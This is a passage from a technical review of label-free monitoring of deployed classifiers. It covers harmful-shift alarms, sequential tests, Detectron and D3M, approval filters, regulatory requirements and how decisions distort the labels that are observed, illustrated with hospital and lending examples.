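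The method's theory assumes that the improvements people prefer all point in roughly the same direction and that the grader's mistakes point elsewhere. If people confirm mainly clear-cut cases, unusual but good responses can look like mistakes, and the method will reverse correct verdicts. The method also measures agreement with preferences, which differs from accuracy because people can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

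## Monitoring deployed systems without labels

A hospital with a tissue classifier has to decide each week whether to keep using it. A monitor checks each new batch of unlabeled patches to decide whether to raise an alarm. After an alarm, someone might label a sample, retrain the classifier or withdraw it. Because the check is repeated for every batch, small chances of error add up.

### Input alarms and accuracy alarms

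Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor because changes in them are visible without labels. But the same rise in dark patches made the crude tissue detector more accurate under label shift and less accurate under covariate shift, so an alarm about the inputs could accompany either a rise or a fall in accuracy. Leest and colleagues report that engineers still rely on such measures, although these correlate only weakly with actual performance losses.

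Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should fire only for harmful shifts, meaning those that raise the model's error by more than a tolerance the user has set. Three quantities describe how well a monitor does this:

- The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the error has not risen by more than the tolerance.
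- Power is the probability of an alarm when it has.
- Detection delay is the time, or the number of inputs, between the harmful change and the alarm.

A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces power and delays detection. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes the usual approach of fixing a limit on false alarms and then trying to shorten the average time to a correct alarm.

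### What a daily batch of 500 can show

Suppose the hospital processes 500 patches a day and its estimator, like ATC, counts each prediction as right or wrong. At an estimated accuracy of 80%, the standard error of one day's estimate is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/500}$, or about 1.79 points. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the alarm threshold is $80-1.645\times1.79=77.1\%$.

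Over 30 days without change, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the 30 days, which lowers the threshold to 74.7%. The table gives the chance of an alarm on any one day after accuracy drops and the average number of days until the alarm, assuming the estimator is right on average.

| Accuracy after the drop (%) | Daily chance of alarm, threshold 77.1% | Average days to alarm | Daily chance of alarm, threshold 74.7% | Average days to alarm |
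|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 31% | 3.3 | 4% | 25 |
| 77 | 51% | 2.0 | 12% | 8.6 |
| 75 | 86% | 1.2 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 70 | 100% | 1.0 | 99% | 1.0 |

With the correction, the monitor would usually catch a five-point drop within a few days, but a two-point drop could go unnoticed for most of a month. Larger batches help, since a week's 3,500 patches give a standard error of 0.7 points.

Larger batches do not correct an estimator that is wrong on average after the shift. For the Telegram classifier described earlier, the difference-of-confidences estimate never fell by more than 3.5 points, while true accuracy fell by 21. A monitor with a tolerance of five points would never have raised an alert, however many messages it processed.

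### Tests that allow continuous checking

Dividing the allowed false alarm rate among a fixed number of days wastes power because it ignores the overlap between successive tests, each of which reuses all the earlier data. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate as data arrived, and the share of runs in which the bound had failed at least once soon exceeded 10%. Versions corrected for repeated testing were valid but looser than a bound designed for continuous use.

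Their own test uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with a stated probability, so the user can check at any time and stop at any time. It needs labels, though these may arrive late or in batches. It works as follows:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound $\hat U_S$ on the model's error on labeled source data.
2. After each new labeled target example, or each batch, update a lower confidence bound $\hat L_T^{(t)}$ on the average error so far.
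3. Raise an alarm when $\hat L_T^{(t)}>\hat U_S+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tol}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tol}}$ is the tolerance.

If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of failing, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the target distribution keeps changing. In one simulation with 1,000 source examples, the upper bound on source error was about 2.5 points above the measured source error. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound on target error would then have to exceed the measured source error by about 7.5 points to raise an alarm.

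Tests on corrupted images of handwritten digits show why it's worth measuring harm directly. Moving the digit within the image was the only corruption that consistently raised the network's error by more than the tolerance of ten points, even though it looks to a person like the mildest change.

Because the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, a long period of low error can mask a later rise. Suppose the error is 20% for 100 days and then 30%. Even without sampling noise, the running average takes another 100 days to reach 25%. One remedy is to start a new test at each time point and raise an alarm when any of them does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the average time to a false alarm is still at least $1/\delta$ steps, where $\delta$ is the false alarm probability of each test. With daily steps and $\delta=0.05$, the guaranteed average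 is only 20 days, so a hospital that wants at most one false alarm a year on average would need $\delta=1/365$. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyzes a detection scheme of this general kind and finds that the expected delay varies inversely with the rise in error.

### Replacing the labels with predicted mistakes

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt this test to unlabeled data. They train a second model on labeled source data to predict the first model's error on each input, then count an input as a probable mistake if its predicted error exceeds a chosen cutoff. The second model's predictions can be imprecise as long as they rank most inputs with large errors above those with small errors.

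For example, suppose the tissue classifier is wrong on 20 of every 100 source patches, and the second model flags 17, of which 14 are mistakes and 3 are false flags. At the hospital, the second model later flags 30 of every 100 patches. If false flags have not become more common, at least 27 of the 30 are mistakes. The test subtracts a margin for sampling error and raises an alarm if the result is still far enough above the source error of 20.

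The "if" is the method's main assumption. A new dye could violate it by making the second model flag patches that the classifier still gets right, which would give the hospital a false alarm. Even when the assumption holds, the method can miss a drop in accuracy. If the labeling rule changes but the inputs do not, the share of flagged patches stays at 17 and the hospital gets no alarm.

Amoukou and colleagues also propose a more powerful version, which compares the 27 with the 14 mistakes that the second model found on source data. However, this version can raise an alarm when total error hasn't changed. If the classifier still makes 20 mistakes per 100 patches but the second model now recognizes 19 of them, the count rises from 14 to 19. The guarantee against false alarms covers only the mistakes that the second model recognizes.

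The main experiments use the more powerful version. The table compares it with a simpler method that applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's test directly to the predicted errors. The false discovery proportion is the share of alarms that were false.

| Shifts | Method | Power | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, four tabular datasets | Share of flagged inputs | 83% | 11% |
| Simulated, four tabular datasets | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
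| US Census, other states and years | Share of flagged inputs | 48% | 1.9% |
| US Census, other states and years | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

A simulated shift counted as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors. The 83% therefore measures how well predicted errors replace labels, not how many real drops in accuracy the test would find. The census results are more informative about use in practice. The models predicted whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, and any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful. This partly explains why the test missed half of the increases. Its alarms came about 430 inputs after the shift on average.

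### Detectron and D3M

A trained critic can also serve as an alarm. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) present Detectron, which tests whether critics find it easier to disagree with the classifier on new inputs than on source inputs:

1. Train a critic to predict the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the classifier on a small batch of $n$ target inputs. Each target input has a weight of $1/(n+1)$, so disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than getting one more training example right.
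2. Remove the inputs on which the critic disagreed and train another critic on the rest, up to a total of five.
3. Record the share of the batch on which any critic disagreed with the classifier.
4. Do the same for 100 batches of held-back source inputs. This can be done before deployment.
5. Raise an alarm if the target share exceeds the 95th percentile of the source shares.

The test counts disagreements on the same inputs the critics trained on. This inflates the count, but it inflates the source baseline in the same way, so the test can use every target input, a big advantage with batches of ten. A second version compares the entropy (uncertainty) of the critics' combined predictions instead of counting disagreements.

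*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which avoids training critics after deployment. The classifier's last layer is a probability distribution over weights, and each draw from it gives a slightly different classifier. D3M records the largest disagreement between any of these and the classifier's usual predictions, and compares it with the largest disagreement on source batches. The hospital does not need the training data, which privacy rules may prevent it from keeping, or the computing power to train networks. But the developer has to build the classifier with such a layer.

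The table gives the percentage of harmful shifts detected for three batch sizes.

| Dataset | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron, disagreement | 37 | 54 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron, entropy | 35 | 56 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 40 | 45 | 74 |
| Tissue patches | Detectron, disagreement | 97 | 100 | 96 |
| Tissue patches | Detectron, entropy | 97 | 100 | 100 |
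| Tissue patches | D3M | 89 | 93 | 99 |
| Heart disease records | Detectron, disagreement | 24 | 57 | 82 |
| Heart disease records | Detectron, entropy | 45 | 88 | 100 |
| Heart disease records | D3M | 38 | 25 | 69 |

With ten patches, Detectron almost always detected the change of hospital, while Lipton and colleagues' test, which compares the classifier's predictions on source and target, detected it 16% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M as comparable to the best alternatives, but their comparison favors it. They allowed D3M a false alarm rate of 10%, while their figures for Detectron are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%. They also left out the entropy version of Detectron. D3M's results varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for 50 heart disease records.

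High detection rates on harmful shifts don't show that a test ignores harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues measured false alarms only on source data, and their theorem proves that enough extra disagreement implies a change in the inputs, not a loss of accuracy. If a classifier remains accurate on patches with a new dye, but other classifiers that fit its training data can disagree with it on those patches, Detectron can raise a false alarm.

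Detectron is also a test for a single batch. To run it daily for a month at the corrected false alarm rate of one in 600, the hospital would need at least 600 source batches for the baseline instead of 100, and would have to train up to five critics for each. Extending D3M's baseline takes much less compute because it involves no training.

The loss used to train the critics affects the results too. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant and colleagues replaced Detectron's loss with their corrected one and repeated the heart disease test 500 times at each batch size. The AUC, here the probability that a shifted batch gets a higher score than an unshifted one, rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 records, from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.000 with 50. They used the dataset's five levels of disease severity because the two losses are equivalent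 when there are only two classes, as in a tumor detector.

### Approval instead of an alarm

When one of these tests raises no alarm, accuracy may be fine, or the batch may have been too small to show a drop. The suitability filter that Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2025 instead approves the classifier for a set of unlabeled data only if there is significant evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than an agreed margin.

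Suppose the hospital requires at least 77% accuracy and has 500 patches. At a 5% error rate, an alarm requires an estimate below 73.9%, and approval requires one above 80.1%. An estimate of 78% leads to neither. For a hospital deciding whether to start using a classifier, requiring approval is safer than relying on the absence of an alarm, because a small sample makes both approval and alarms harder to trigger. Like the alarms, the filter relies on signals from the classifier's outputs, so it can approve a bad classifier if a shift leaves those signals misleadingly good.

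### Evidence from hospitals, pipelines and radar

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records from internal medicine wards, where a model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later half-year periods. Performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. This is the most useful part of the test because the shift was real but did no harm. They then trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added increasing shares of patients from other age groups. Performance dropped, and D3M and all the compared methods detected the change. Both tests used past records, so they don't show how clinicians would respond to live alarms. Nguyen and colleagues suggest logging the alarms for periodic review by data stewards or the committee that oversees the hospital's models.

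False alarms can also harm patients. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that if Detectron clears a model for two hospitals but not a third, patients at the third may receive worse care. They recommend collecting more diverse training data instead of relying on the alarm.

People can respond usefully to an alarm only if they can find its cause. Leest and colleagues point out that a changed population may call for retraining, while a broken data pipeline needs repair. The size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance, because a failed table join that empties a whole group of columns might matter little, while a short delay in updating one feature could do serious damage. They propose reproducing each fault on labeled data, which also gives an estimate of how much performance a repair would recover. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, modeling population changes and pipeline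 faults separately generally improved the estimates of both current performance and the gain from repair.

For radar detectors, Zang and colleagues propose using estimated accuracy to decide when to retrain. Confirming a radar target usually takes manual checking or a second information source, so labels arrive late or never. Retraining on a fixed schedule takes a lot of resources and can make a detector worse if it learns from its own wrong predictions. Overconfidence after a shift would inflate the accuracy estimate and delay retraining. Their evidence comes from public radar recordings, not from a detector in service.

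### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. An alarm that detects only changes in inputs gives little information about performance. The Act does not specify whether an accuracy estimate made without labels would meet this requirement.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several recent detectors, including those of Amoukou, Nguyen and their colleagues, and finds that none connects its alarms to a governance assessment or a response procedure. A provider would have to add both and document the assumption behind the monitor. An auditor can't properly interpret a 5% false alarm rate without knowing that it depends on, for example, a stable share of false flags.

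### When decisions change the labels

Many monitoring plans use label-free estimates until the true outcomes arrive and then check the estimates against them. This works only if acting on the predictions doesn't affect which outcomes people observe.

Suppose a bank's model screens 1,000 loan applicants. It rejects 200, of whom 120 would have defaulted, and approves 800, of whom 80 default. The model is right about 840 applicants, or 84%. But the bank only learns the outcomes of approved loans, where the model's accuracy is 90%. If only 60 of the next 200 rejected applicants would have defaulted and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 78%, but the accuracy the bank can measure stays at 90%. Leest and colleagues mention a similar case in fraud detection, where a manual investigation may be needed to confirm a fraud. If investigators only look at the transactions the model flags, the frauds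 it misses are discovered later, through customers' complaints, or not at all.

The bank could approve a random 5% of the applicants whom the model would reject. Out of 10,000 applicants, this would give the bank 100 outcomes it otherwise wouldn't observe. Sampling error in this group would then contribute a standard error of about one point to the estimate of the model's overall accuracy. At the original default rate, about 60 of these 100 applicants would default.

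In a hospital, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to die within 14 days, and 60 of them would die without extra care. If the staff respond and save 30, the hospital will record 30 deaths among the 100 flagged patients, and the model's precision will appear to be 30% instead of 60%. A monitor that uses these labels would raise a false alarm. If the hospital then used the same records to recalibrate its label-free estimator, the estimates would be too low for the patients the model had helped most. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received extra care because of a warning and exclude their outcomes from the calibration data, which leaves it with few labels for the patients at highest risk.
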